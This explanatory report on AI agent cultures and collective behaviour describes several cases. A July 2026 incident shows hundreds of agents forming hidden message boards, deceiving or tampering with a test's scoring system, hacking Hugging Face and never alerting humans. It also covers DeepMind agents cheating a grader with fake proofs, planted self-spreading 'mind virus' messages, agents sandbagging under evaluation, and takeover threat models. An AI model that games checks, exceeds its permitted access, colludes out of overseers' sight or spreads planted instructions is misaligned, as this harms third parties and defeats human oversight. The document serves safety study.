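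Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15 per cent counted as autonomous and 55 per cent as influenced by humans, with the rest in between. Li traced six of the site's most famous phenomena to the accounts that started them, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The site's operators had encouraged one of the six phenomena. Four accounts had produced about a third of all comments. Security researchers had found that the 1.5 million agents the site claimed at the time belonged to about 17,000 people.

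Timing is imperfect evidence of human involvement. An agent might post irregularly because its computer crashed, and Li found no link between irregular timing and promotional language, though one might expect a link if humans were using agents for marketing. A 44-hour shutdown gave the method some support. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 88 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, far more than usual.

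Even the genuine exchanges were shallow. Nearly 94 per cent of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment. Li also estimated that a thread's distinctive features lost more than half their strength with each reply, whether or not a human had started the thread. At the slower of these two rates of loss, only about 38 per cent would be left after one reply, which makes reply chains a poor way to pass on a religion.

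Other studies found more social influence. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted the norms of their communities. But according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), earlier research found that behaviour on Moltbook depended mostly on the file describing an agent's personality and much less on how other agents reacted. Both could be true if agents pick up a community's style but keep the interests their owners gave them. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) compares the site to cultural transmission because old posts stay up and influence later ones, so habits can accumulate. But Meta could presumably stop this by closing the site, which it bought in March 2026, according to a news report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

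### From one AI system to the next

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the stronger case by designing ideas, which they called mind viruses, to spread between agents. In one experiment, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then forgot the conversation except for what they had saved in their files. The researchers planted an idea in the first agent and counted how often each new agent saved it in a form likely to make that agent pass it on. If that happens with probability *p*, the idea spreads when each carrier meets more than 1/*p* others.

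Some of the ideas easily met this condition. Carriers that had stored the message in the file that defines their personality passed it on in 55 per cent of meetings, so each would need two meetings to meet the condition. Carriers that had stored it elsewhere passed it on in only 17 per cent and would need six. The rates held up as messages passed repeatedly from agent to agent with no human in between. These figures are for messages requesting an action, such as saving an advertisement. Beliefs were harder to pass on intact, and harmful ones spread less well than harmless ones.

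How easily agents were persuaded depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the researchers planted the message in its own files, and warned the other agent instead. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to persuade as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so more capable models weren't always safer. Idle agents were more vulnerable than busy ones, partly because busy carriers got distracted and didn't spread the message. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune, and some warned agents talked the carrier out of it.

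The researchers then built their own copy of Moltbook, where messages had to spread through public posts. The same methods failed there because agents were more suspicious and each repost diluted the message until it stopped spreading. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread such messages, but none was very successful. So an idea can keep spreading from one AI to another, at least when somebody has designed it to and the agents are idle and unsuspecting. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the present risk limited, but warn that an idea that had reached many agents would be hard to remove, because any agent that still had it could spread it again.

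### Copied without aims

A belief can recruit people, survive bans and turn up in new AI models without having any aims. Biologists and philosophers call something that gets itself copied a replicator. Chain letters, for example, promise luck to people who forward them because people threw away letters without that promise. If postage doubled, a chain letter wouldn't rewrite itself to save money, though a version that was cheaper to send might replace it.

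The way beliefs changed in the mind-virus experiment fits this description well. One message began as a call for AI rights, but after several hops only a vague promise to treat the next mind as real remained. Another claimed that AI agents depended on American technology and should therefore support American dominance. Later agents passed on loyalty to Linux and to the type of processor they were running on. In both cases, the copying continued while the original cause disappeared. An agent that wanted American dominance would have kept that goal and tried another way of promoting it.

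The AI systems that spread a belief may be agents even if the belief itself is not. When Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced a belief in AI supremacy to a team of coding agents, some of the agents abandoned their work and discussed how to isolate those that hadn't adopted the belief. A belief with no aims of its own can be dangerous when it spreads among agents that plan, as many human ideologies have been.

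Lopez takes two views of the spiral personas seriously. The first, which Lopez thinks is mostly right, is that the personas happened to develop habits that made people spread them, much as parasites evolve. The second is that the persona is an agent that uses people deliberately and merely runs on the language model. An investigator could test the second view by changing which methods produce new personas. If seeds stopped working and letters to politicians started working, an agent that wanted more personas would switch to letters. Nobody seems to have tried this.

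One reader objected that the comparison with parasites left out the people. The reader argued that describing Christianity as a text that infects its hosts and makes them build halls to read it aloud in would explain very little, since Christians spread the Bible because they believe it. Spiral users may likewise believe that they are helping a mind in distress. Another reader replied that the personas that spread best will claim to be conscious whether or not they are. Both are right, but the first reader's point matters more for prediction, because we can't predict which ideas will spread without considering why people copy them. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, examines what the comparison with parasites predicts, which is the right way to test it.

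### Why a runaway culture may not arrive

Developers can retrain a model, filter its training data or withdraw it. Companies have learned to suppress Sydney, and Lopez urges them to leave spiral writings out of future training data. No earlier culture has had carriers that somebody could edit. But when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many users grieved as if for a friend, and within days their protests persuaded the company to bring it back. People can also run open models, which no developer can recall.

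People choose what they read and which chatbots they use, and they teach their children to be careful. This protects them as long as they have alternatives. Kulveit and colleagues worry that opting out will become hard once most conversation and entertainment passes through AI, just as it is hard to deal with a court today without a lawyer. The GPT-4o episode also shows that choice and correction can conflict. The people who demanded the model's return were using the same consumer power that is supposed to keep culture serving people's interests.

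Another reason for doubt is that AI culture might become more uniform. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose the rarer features of the original data. The same year, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who received story ideas from AI wrote stories that readers liked better but that resembled one another more. Evolution needs variation, so selection would have less effect if AI culture converged on the same inoffensive average.

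The wiki data show how this pull works. De Marzo and colleagues considered pairs of competing forms, such as "CONFIRMED" and "confirmed", and fitted this rule:

chance of writing A = *μ*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *μ*<sub>A</sub> − *μ*<sub>B</sub>) × A's share of the uses on the page

Here *μ*<sub>A</sub> is the chance that an agent writes A out of habit, whatever it sees, and *μ*<sub>B</sub> is the same for B. If both are zero, agents only copy, and the outcome depends on who wrote first and on luck. In an invented example, *μ*<sub>A</sub> is 0.20 and *μ*<sub>B</sub> is 0.05. If A has a tenth of the uses on a page, the next agent writes A with probability 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.275. If each new group of agents copies the one before, A's share will settle at 80 per cent, wherever it started.

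On the real wiki, the two habits added up to 0.28 on average for features such as capital letters and number formats, but only 0.09 for terms the agents had coined there. The models' defaults therefore kept pulling the style back towards normal, while the first writers' choices determined how new terms were used. The pull of the defaults is only limited reassurance, because procedures and claims about the right answer can also be new, and they matter more than capital letters.

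Similarity among AI systems is also dangerous because a message that persuades one copy of a model will probably persuade the others. In a mixed population, the message would eventually reach an agent, like Claude Sonnet 4.6, that refuses to pass it on. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect beliefs to survive less well among varied agents, so if AI systems grow more alike, they may produce fewer strange ideas but be worse at stopping the ones that appear.

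## What groups of AI agents have done in experiments and incidents

When Hammond and colleagues surveyed the risks of multi-agent systems in February 2025, they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. At least one serious candidate has appeared since then. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found one another during a test, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and divided up the work of attacking another company. In a Google DeepMind experiment published that September, 100 agents split into cheats, protesters and a majority that noticed nothing. These cases leave little doubt that AI agents can act together on a large scale, but researchers disagree about whether such a group is one agent.

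### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, which means many agents had a task that nobody could complete within the rules.

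*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two nonprofit AI safety organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed traces of other agents in software they all used, and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

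Within hours, the agents found a way to produce correct flags without completing their tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring system would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, so hundreds of them worked on deceiving or tampering with the scoring system. As far as Wijk and colleagues can tell, OpenAI had never included that check, and the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

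Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents hoped to find records there from earlier runs of the test. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers and others repeated it. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board soon joined the attack, and about 700 took part overall. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive was to find out how the scoring worked, more than to steal answers. They had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour:

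| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents or strengthening the group | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. About 60 seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scoring, and about 30 to find solutions or earlier attempts.

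The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. The model that produced them, GPT-5.6 Sol, also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The rest ran under reduced safeguards on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their reading and warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The counts of messages and participants are more reliable than the descriptions of teamwork.

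### Coordination, sacrifice and dissent

About ten hours after the board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and let it take over. The newcomer decided to delegate and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with the newcomer.

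The agents also made rules for sharing equipment, using words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. In one case, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped answering. A teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and took over when nobody objected. The missing agent came back and thanked the teammate. The rules didn't always work well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. After agents had posted under each other's names, at least 19 began signing their messages cryptographically, though one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

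Some experiments were likely to ruin the volunteer's chance of passing the test. Recruiters looked for agents that had little time left or had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have. One agent told a volunteer to proceed only if it would accept "permadeath". Another volunteer tried to force its own system to restart and was never heard from again. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to try it. But agents did not always put the group first. The agent that first proposed a series of risky experiments on the scoring cancelled its own experiment because it judged the risk to its score too great.

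Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. For example, an agent stops running once it submits its work, so it can never see how that work is scored. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they stopped running, when it could help only other agents.

Many agents recognised that the attack had nothing to do with their assigned task. One wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Few agents objected, and most of those objected only to particular actions. One agent decided not to take part. Another carried on with the attack but chose not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed.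 Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) suggests that the lack of whistleblowers may be partly a selection effect. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents most likely to object may never have seen it. If so, the group may have formed more by attracting willing agents than by corrupting reluctant ones.

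### Cheating and protest in DeepMind's experiment

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, a Google DeepMind paper summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, describes 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had to prove 71 mathematical statements ranging from simple exercises to unsolved problems. The researchers gave them a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library that automatically received every accepted proof, whereas OpenAI's agents had improvised their means of communication in secret. The DeepMind agents' instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it.

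The 100 agents solved 37 problems properly in the first 57 minutes. Then one discovered that the automatic grader would accept a certain kind of fake proof. Over the next 27 minutes, agents used fake proofs to "solve" the other 34 problems. Nine agents ignored the rule against cheating, 5 refused at first but then gave in, 24 refused and protested, and 62 never found out about the fake proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* adds that the researchers saw the same behaviour in independent runs.

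Each fake proof made the next one more likely. It went into the library, where other agents could learn the trick and see that the threat of detection was empty. One agent decided that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Each fake proof also took a problem away from the honest agents, because only the first agent to solve a problem got credit for it. This runaway process stopped only when the problems ran out. The incentives explain it well enough that we don't need to suppose the group as a whole wanted anything.

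The protesters checked proofs in the library, warned other agents, refused to continue and asked the organisers to disqualify the cheats. One tested whether the trick worked, declined to use it, publicised the problem and quit. None of this stopped the cheating. The agents had no way to challenge a proof or remove it from the library, and nobody read the complaints channel during the run.

DeepMind's 24 protesters are not directly comparable with the three to six OpenAI agents that only considered alerting a human. Unlike OpenAI's agents, DeepMind's had an explicit rule to defend and somewhere to complain, and they had not come together by looking for ways to cheat. They also ran on a different company's model. At least one protester suspected that the organisers were testing its honesty, which makes the protests weaker evidence of what agents would do when nobody seemed to be testing them.

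The paper bases its recommendations on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as pastures and fisheries. The researchers want swarms to have graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with repeated offences, and rules that members help make. They also want developers to give agents open communication channels that people can monitor. According to The Indian Express, they argue that agents without permitted channels will create hidden ones. They think repairing the grader is a poor solution on its own, because cheating agents can look for new flaws faster than people can fix them.

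The main evidence for the claim about hidden channels comes from OpenAI's agents. Besides using the board in July, they pooled answers on a small public wiki in mid-June. Clark reports that they made about 18,000 posts there, though they were only supposed to be able to read the internet. But this doesn't show that agents with open channels will avoid hidden ones. Testing that would require running similar swarms with and without permitted channels and counting the hidden channels in each. The cheating also spread through DeepMind's own library faster than the protesters could organise. Open channels help people catch a problem early only if somebody is watching and has the power to step in.

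### Measuring what a group adds

Agents that coordinate don't always achieve more than agents working separately. Anderson describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a coordinated swarm searched software for security flaws, while independent agents each searched a different part of it. Both groups found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of computation. Anderson thinks coordination matters more in a real attack, where defenders respond and one agent's discovery may be useless until another combines it with something else. Anthropic also reports that agents cooperate well when they can treat each other as tools, with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

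In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Christoph Riedl tried to measure whether a group of language models is more than the sum of its parts. His method distinguishes redundant information, which each member carries separately, from synergistic information, which exists only in the combination. Two clocks showing the same time carry redundant information. An example of synergistic information is whether two people's coin tosses match, because you can't learn anything about that until you see both coins.

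*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes how Riedl applied information decomposition to groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. The agents didn't know how many others there were or what they had guessed. After each round, they learned only whether the group's guess was too high or too low. Some groups got no further help. In other groups, the agents had personas or were instructed to think about one another.

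An invented example shows why the members of such a group have to act differently to reach a shared goal. Suppose ten agents each choose a whole number, and the total has to be 47. If they all reason identically and choose the same number, the total will be a multiple of ten, so it can't be 47. If three of them choose 4 and the other seven choose 5, the total is 47.

In Riedl's study, the groups with no extra help showed strong synergy over time but little alignment towards the common target. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups did better when they had both (interaction coefficient 0.24, *p* = 0.014). So synergy alone is poor evidence of a group agent, because a group can have a lot of it and still be bad at pursuing any goal. The game is also very simple. To apply the same measure to the Hugging Face board, researchers would need comparable moment-to-moment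 data on hundreds of agents doing very different jobs.

Groups can also fail in ways that their members don't. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents that competed for resources such as computing power or market share, worked in a chain where each agent saw only what earlier agents had produced, or combined their opinions into a group decision. An earlier version of the paper, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), reports that the groups reproduced familiar failures of human societies without being instructed to, and that safeguards on individual agents cannot prevent this by themselves. For example, if the first agent in a chain misreads a document and the others see only its summary, the final answer will be wrong even if every agent after the first works carefully.

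Anderson mentions two related results. Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showed that agents which each accept correction can form a group that doesn't accept it. Neither result requires the group to have a goal of its own, but both suggest that a developer could test one copy of a model thoroughly and still be surprised by what many copies do together.

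### Goals, obstacles and lost members

By Dennett's standard, the Hugging Face group looks much like an agent. Someone who knew only that it was looking for a way to satisfy the scoring system could have predicted that it would search for records of earlier tests, follow any promising route to them and lose interest when they turned out to be useless. The main coordinator did lose interest in the attack after other agents found no connection between Hugging Face's servers and the test.

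The group also met some of List's conditions. It had a shared, though false, picture of how the scoring worked, as well as projects, agents in charge of them, and rules for vetoing a plan. These rules worked too unevenly to settle every disagreement, so the group resembled a hastily formed committee more than an established company.

The goal was probably not emergent. Agents with impossible tasks were already trying to cheat before they found the board, and cooperation gave them better ways to do it. The agents' willingness to sacrifice their own score for the "collective" is a stronger candidate for an emergent goal, since it was not part of any task. But a researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Anderson likewise reports that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under a coordinator was an important reason they deferred to one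 another. Each copy may therefore have already had the habit when it joined the group.

The group adjusted to obstacles. It pursued several ways of deceiving the scoring system at once and moved agents between them as their prospects changed. When Hugging Face shut the intruders out on 13 July, agents went back to attacking software inside OpenAI. This is weaker evidence of group agency than it sounds, because a single agent working alone would also try something else. Under the causal test that Kenton and colleagues propose, an investigator would check whether the group changes course when its actions have different consequences. For example, the investigator could have posted convincing proof that OpenAI would accept the flags the agents already had. If the projects had then stopped, that would have shown that they served to raise the agents' scores, whereas if the agents had kept recruiting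 volunteers and gathering stolen access, that would have shown that the group had begun to pursue something beyond the test.

DeepMind's swarm looks much less like one agent. Its members began with the same assignment, but once the cheating started, some tried to undo what others were doing. Removing the agent that found the trick would probably have changed little, because its method was already in the library. In Critch's terms, the cheating was a robust agent-agnostic process.

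OpenAI's group could also survive the loss of individual members, as when the founder handed over to its successor, but not the loss of most of them. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same time, including the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some external process ended them. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest. Because coordinators and ordinary members disappeared together, the incident doesn't show whether the group depended on its leaders or on having enough agents.

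None of these groups kept itself going after losing its task or its computers. According to Clark, activity on the wiki plummeted a day after OpenAI found out about it, probably because the company intervened. DeepMind's agents ran out of problems to work on. OpenAI's agents broke into outside computers and used some of them to reach the internet, but stopped when their runs ended. The companies supplied the outside input, *h* in the earlier calculation, every time they launched a batch of agents, and activity faded when the launches stopped.

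But messages can outlast the agents that write them. More agents found OpenAI's board after 13 July and copied the earlier users' practice of signing messages. Anderson describes a similar case with Anthropic's model Mythos 5. During tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of the model coordinated across test runs through public code repositories and used accounts that earlier agents had created.

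The behaviour can also return after the messages are gone. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents first communicated unexpectedly in May. On 6 July, while dealing with a security problem, the company replaced the software that held their messages, which wiped a message board it hadn't detected. OpenAI restarted its experiments the next day. By the evening of 8 July, new agents had created two more boards, and the founder of the second didn't know about the first. No group survived the wipe in any ordinary sense, but the behaviour returned because the same kinds of agents were in the same situation.

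Anderson worries that repeated clean-ups could favour the groups that hide best or are hardest to remove. He also expects swarms to have more ambitious goals than individual agents, because an agent with a large aim gets stuck more often and has more reason to seek help. He admits the evidence from July is mixed. Agents did seek help after getting stuck, but even while breaking into another company, they were still pursuing the modest aim of passing a test. Ambition could also make a group easier to detect, since large projects need more members and more messages.

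### One mind, a tribe or many copies

Krueger compares AI agents to bees, according to CBS News, and focuses on explaining the behavior of the whole swarm. Bees gather food and fight off predators for the benefit of the hive, and can divide up the work without orders from the queen. On this view, asking what an individual agent wanted may be as unhelpful as asking what a single worker bee wants.

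One weakness of the comparison is that worker bees have little to gain by holding back, because they mostly don't reproduce and instead pass on their genes by helping the colony. OpenAI's agents had their own scores and kept them in mind. They bargained over risky experiments, pressured reluctant volunteers and sometimes backed out. They also needed signatures to know whom to trust. Perhaps a single mind could be that divided, but calling the group one doesn't help much in predicting which agents will agree to a sacrifice.

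Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents formed a tribe rather than what he calls a swarm, in which each member only reacts to its neighbours, like an ant following a scent. Humans form tribes through stronger instincts. They copy their peers, which creates norms; they imitate people with prestige, which creates ideals worth making sacrifices for; and they preserve the ways of the past, which creates institutions. Morris sees all of this on the message board, in the commands the agents invented, the risks they took for each other and the signatures they introduced.

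This explains some details that the hive comparison leaves out. For example, one agent saw another using a personal mailbox on the board, called it a new convention and made one for itself. The idea spread from agent to agent, as customs do. But Morris goes too far when he says these behaviours emerged in the same steps as in human evolution. Language models learn from vast amounts of writing about teams, deadlines and vetoes, so the agents did not have to reinvent human organisation. Morris also says the agents rewrote the record to make themselves look good, as people do. But in the cases Wijk and colleagues examined, agents that thought about altering their transcripts wanted to fool the automatic scoring system, not to protect their reputation with people.

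A simpler explanation is that many copies of one model responded in similar ways to similar tasks. Anderson does not rule out treating the swarm itself as an agent, but he emphasises that failures can be correlated, so when one copy starts to misbehave in some situation, others are likely to do the same. This explains why the board came back after OpenAI wiped it, and why two agents separately invented mailboxes about five hours apart, though only the later version caught on.

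Copies of a model don't always behave alike, though. DeepMind's agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet some cheated and others protested, perhaps because they had different personas and saw different messages. Anderson describes another Anthropic experiment, in which copies of Claude worked on the same software but were told to convert it into different programming languages. The copies often tried to shut each other down, and some resorted to self-replicating malware. Sharing a model evidently isn't enough to make agents cooperate. In July, OpenAI's agents also had nearly the same aim, and one agent's success did not usually come at another's expense. In DeepMind's test, by contrast, each problem could be claimed only once.

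Two experiments would help to separate the three explanations. One would run the same agents on the same tasks with no way to communicate. The other would keep the old message board but bring in agents that run on a different model and have an unrelated task. In their simplest forms, the explanations predict different results:

| Experiment | One mind | A tribe | Many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and task, no communication | The large projects disappear | The large projects disappear | Agents still attempt much the same things separately |
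| Old board, different model, unrelated task | Newcomers take up the group's old aim | Newcomers take up its customs and use them for their own task | Newcomers take up neither |

The second experiment is more informative because only it distinguishes a mind from a tribe. It would need a comparison group without access to the old board, since newcomers might invent similar customs independently. The nearest accidental version is the case of the agents that found the board after 13 July. They adopted one of its customs, but if they had the same kind of task as the earlier agents, any shared aim could have come from the task.

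On the evidence so far, similar copies with similar tasks explain why OpenAI's agents started communicating and why so many were willing to cheat. The tribe comparison helps explain what happened afterwards, when agents passed customs and findings to others that had never run at the same time. Little of this behavior requires a single mind. What a developer should change depends on the cause. If the trouble comes mainly from the copies themselves, the developer needs to retrain the model or stop giving it impossible tasks. If customs also spread it, the developer also has to find and delete the messages, or a better-behaved model may learn from them.

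## How this differs from losing control of a single AI system

The best-known argument about losing control of AI locates the fault inside one system. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces it to two claims that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made influential. The first is that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, so great ability does not guarantee good intentions. The second is that systems with very different goals would have reasons to take the same steps, such as gaining resources and stopping people from switching them off, because those steps help with almost any goal. A machine whose only goal was to make paper clips might kill the people who could stop it. Developers also can't be sure of giving a system the goal they intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts, describes an AI agent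 that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. That mistake was harmless, but a system far more capable than its supervisors could hide such a mistake, resist retraining and seize whatever it needed to prevent interference. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) starts its version of the argument from the premise that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems that plan and that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, military strategy and persuasion.

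### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine oversight, for example by disabling the software that monitors them. In passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they no longer control the results.

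The 2026 edition's section on loss of control covers the active kind and mentions the passive kind only in a footnote. Active loss of control would require systems that can undermine control, tend to do so, and are deployed where they have the chance. Some experts think this will never happen, while others think it could plausibly lead to human extinction. In February 2026, the report concluded that existing systems weren't capable enough, because agents failed at long tasks and showed only rudimentary forms of the necessary abilities in laboratories. That conclusion was soon out of date. By July, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were combining deception, hacking and days of shared work, though they still stopped when their runs ended.

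The evidence on passive loss of control mostly concerns individuals. One study found that after working with AI for a few months, clinicians were about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without it. In another experiment, 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and were less likely to correct a mistake if doing so took extra effort. The report calls it highly speculative that such effects could add up across an economy or a political system, and notes that researchers have no good way to measure this.

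Both active and passive loss of control can involve either a single system or a collective process. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents actively tried, together, to deceive a scoring system. A ministry that let one model decide every benefit claim without checking its decisions would passively lose control to a single system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* allows for scenarios driven by one system or by many, and adds that people might lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous AI.

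*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* concentrates on active loss of control because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that only behaves unpredictably. This is a good reason to worry about agents in particular, but people may also resist correction on behalf of a passive system. If the ministry tried to stop using its model, the company that sells it would object, and so would officials who had forgotten how to assess claims themselves.

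### Christiano's two stories

In 2019, Paul Christiano described a slow failure and a sudden one in a post called *What failure looks like*. In the slow one, "going out with a whimper", AI becomes extremely good at anything people can measure over short periods. For example, an AI can learn to persuade voters by trial and error because it soon finds out whether it succeeded. It can't learn to help them choose well in the same way, because it may take years to find out whether a choice was good.

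So companies raise their profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Investors try to do good with their wealth, but their AI advisers only make them believe they are succeeding. For a while, people notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to fix, and millions of AI systems pursuing simple targets obstruct any larger reform. Many people sense a problem, but they are also getting richer, and there may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

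In the sudden story, "going out with a bang", some AI systems seek influence. Training favours whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well, so developers may be unable to tell it from a system that wants to help. Such systems make themselves useful while that is the best way to gain influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes a few automated systems fail, and the failures spread. The influence-seekers stop cooperating because they now care more about their position after the disaster. Christiano thought the same thing could happen without any visible disaster, for example if military leaders gave an order and their automated forces ignored it.

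He presented both stories as what happens if researchers fail to solve "intent alignment", which means getting an AI to try to do what its operators want. The slow story looks a lot like gradual disempowerment, except that its AI systems are misaligned from the start.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Kasirzadeh distinguishes catastrophes by how they develop. Under her decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and job losses gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

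To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a society can recover from any shock smaller than 100. Each year, AI-related disruption lowers this limit by 10 and repairs raise it by 4, so after ten years the limit is 40. A cyberattack of size 50, which the society could have recovered from before this decade of damage, now destroys it, perhaps within days.

Kasirzadeh describes institutions becoming fragile and then breaking, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may work better than ever while doing less and less for people. A government that monitored only power cuts, bank failures and public trust might therefore miss the danger in an economy that was booming because it no longer depended on people.

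Jedlička points out that both accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters more for a gradual scenario, because a recession, a war or a new law has far more chances to interrupt a process that takes decades than a takeover that takes a week.

### The two worries side by side

| | One misaligned system | A collective process |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The system has a goal its developers didn't intend, and the ability to pursue it | Competition rewards steps that weaken human control, whoever takes them |
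| Speed | Possibly very fast once the system can win | Probably years or decades, perhaps with a sudden collapse at the end |
| Warning signs | Deception or sabotage during tests, which a capable system might hide | Public signs such as falling wages, which people interpret differently |
| What people could switch off | The system, if they act before it spreads | No single thing, and many of the parts provide services people need |
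| Who is responsible | Mainly the developer and whoever deployed the system | Many people and companies, each for a small part |
| Would aligning every system be enough? | Yes, for this danger | Disputed |

Developers can test a single system for dangerous tendencies, but the results are becoming harder to trust. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly recognise tests, and in some experiments they scored lower after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. A collective process may have no intentions to hide, and most of the evidence about it is public. But it is hard to agree on what that evidence means, since a fall in wages could be the start of disempowerment or an ordinary recession. Christiano also feared that if people were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them into doing more.

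A misaligned system is probably easiest to switch off while it still runs in one company's data centre, but an automated economy has no equivalent stage. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done. By then, he said, AIs would be doing almost everything in the world, wouldn't want to go back, and could stop people from undoing the change.

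Turning off the AI may not end the harm either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a single action could start failures that keep spreading through systems that depend on each other after the AI has stopped. If a faulty command burned out electrical transformers across a country, for example, switching off the AI that sent it wouldn't bring back the power. The paper adds that anyone who predicts such a cascade has to explain what would start it, how it would spread and which safeguards would have to fail.

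Responsibility is also harder to assign when many parties contribute to a harm. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "problem of many hands" in large groups of AI agents. When a single model escapes, investigators can start with the company that trained it, but if the pricing agents of forty supermarkets keep food expensive, each supermarket can truthfully say that it only asked its agent to make a profit.

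### Losing control without AI gaining it

When researchers discuss loss of control, they usually mean control of the AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on people's control over their own lives and institutions. It defines control as the ability to set and reliably achieve plausibly attainable goals that wouldn't come about anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun rises whatever anyone does. A farmer who has a large harvest but can't cook also lacks control over whether he eats.

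On this account, a person or group needs four things to be in control:

- They must be able to set goals and change them.
- They need a working control loop, which means finding out what is happening, deciding what to do and doing it.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, a condition known as requisite variety.
- The people and systems they rely on must have goals that are compatible enough with theirs.

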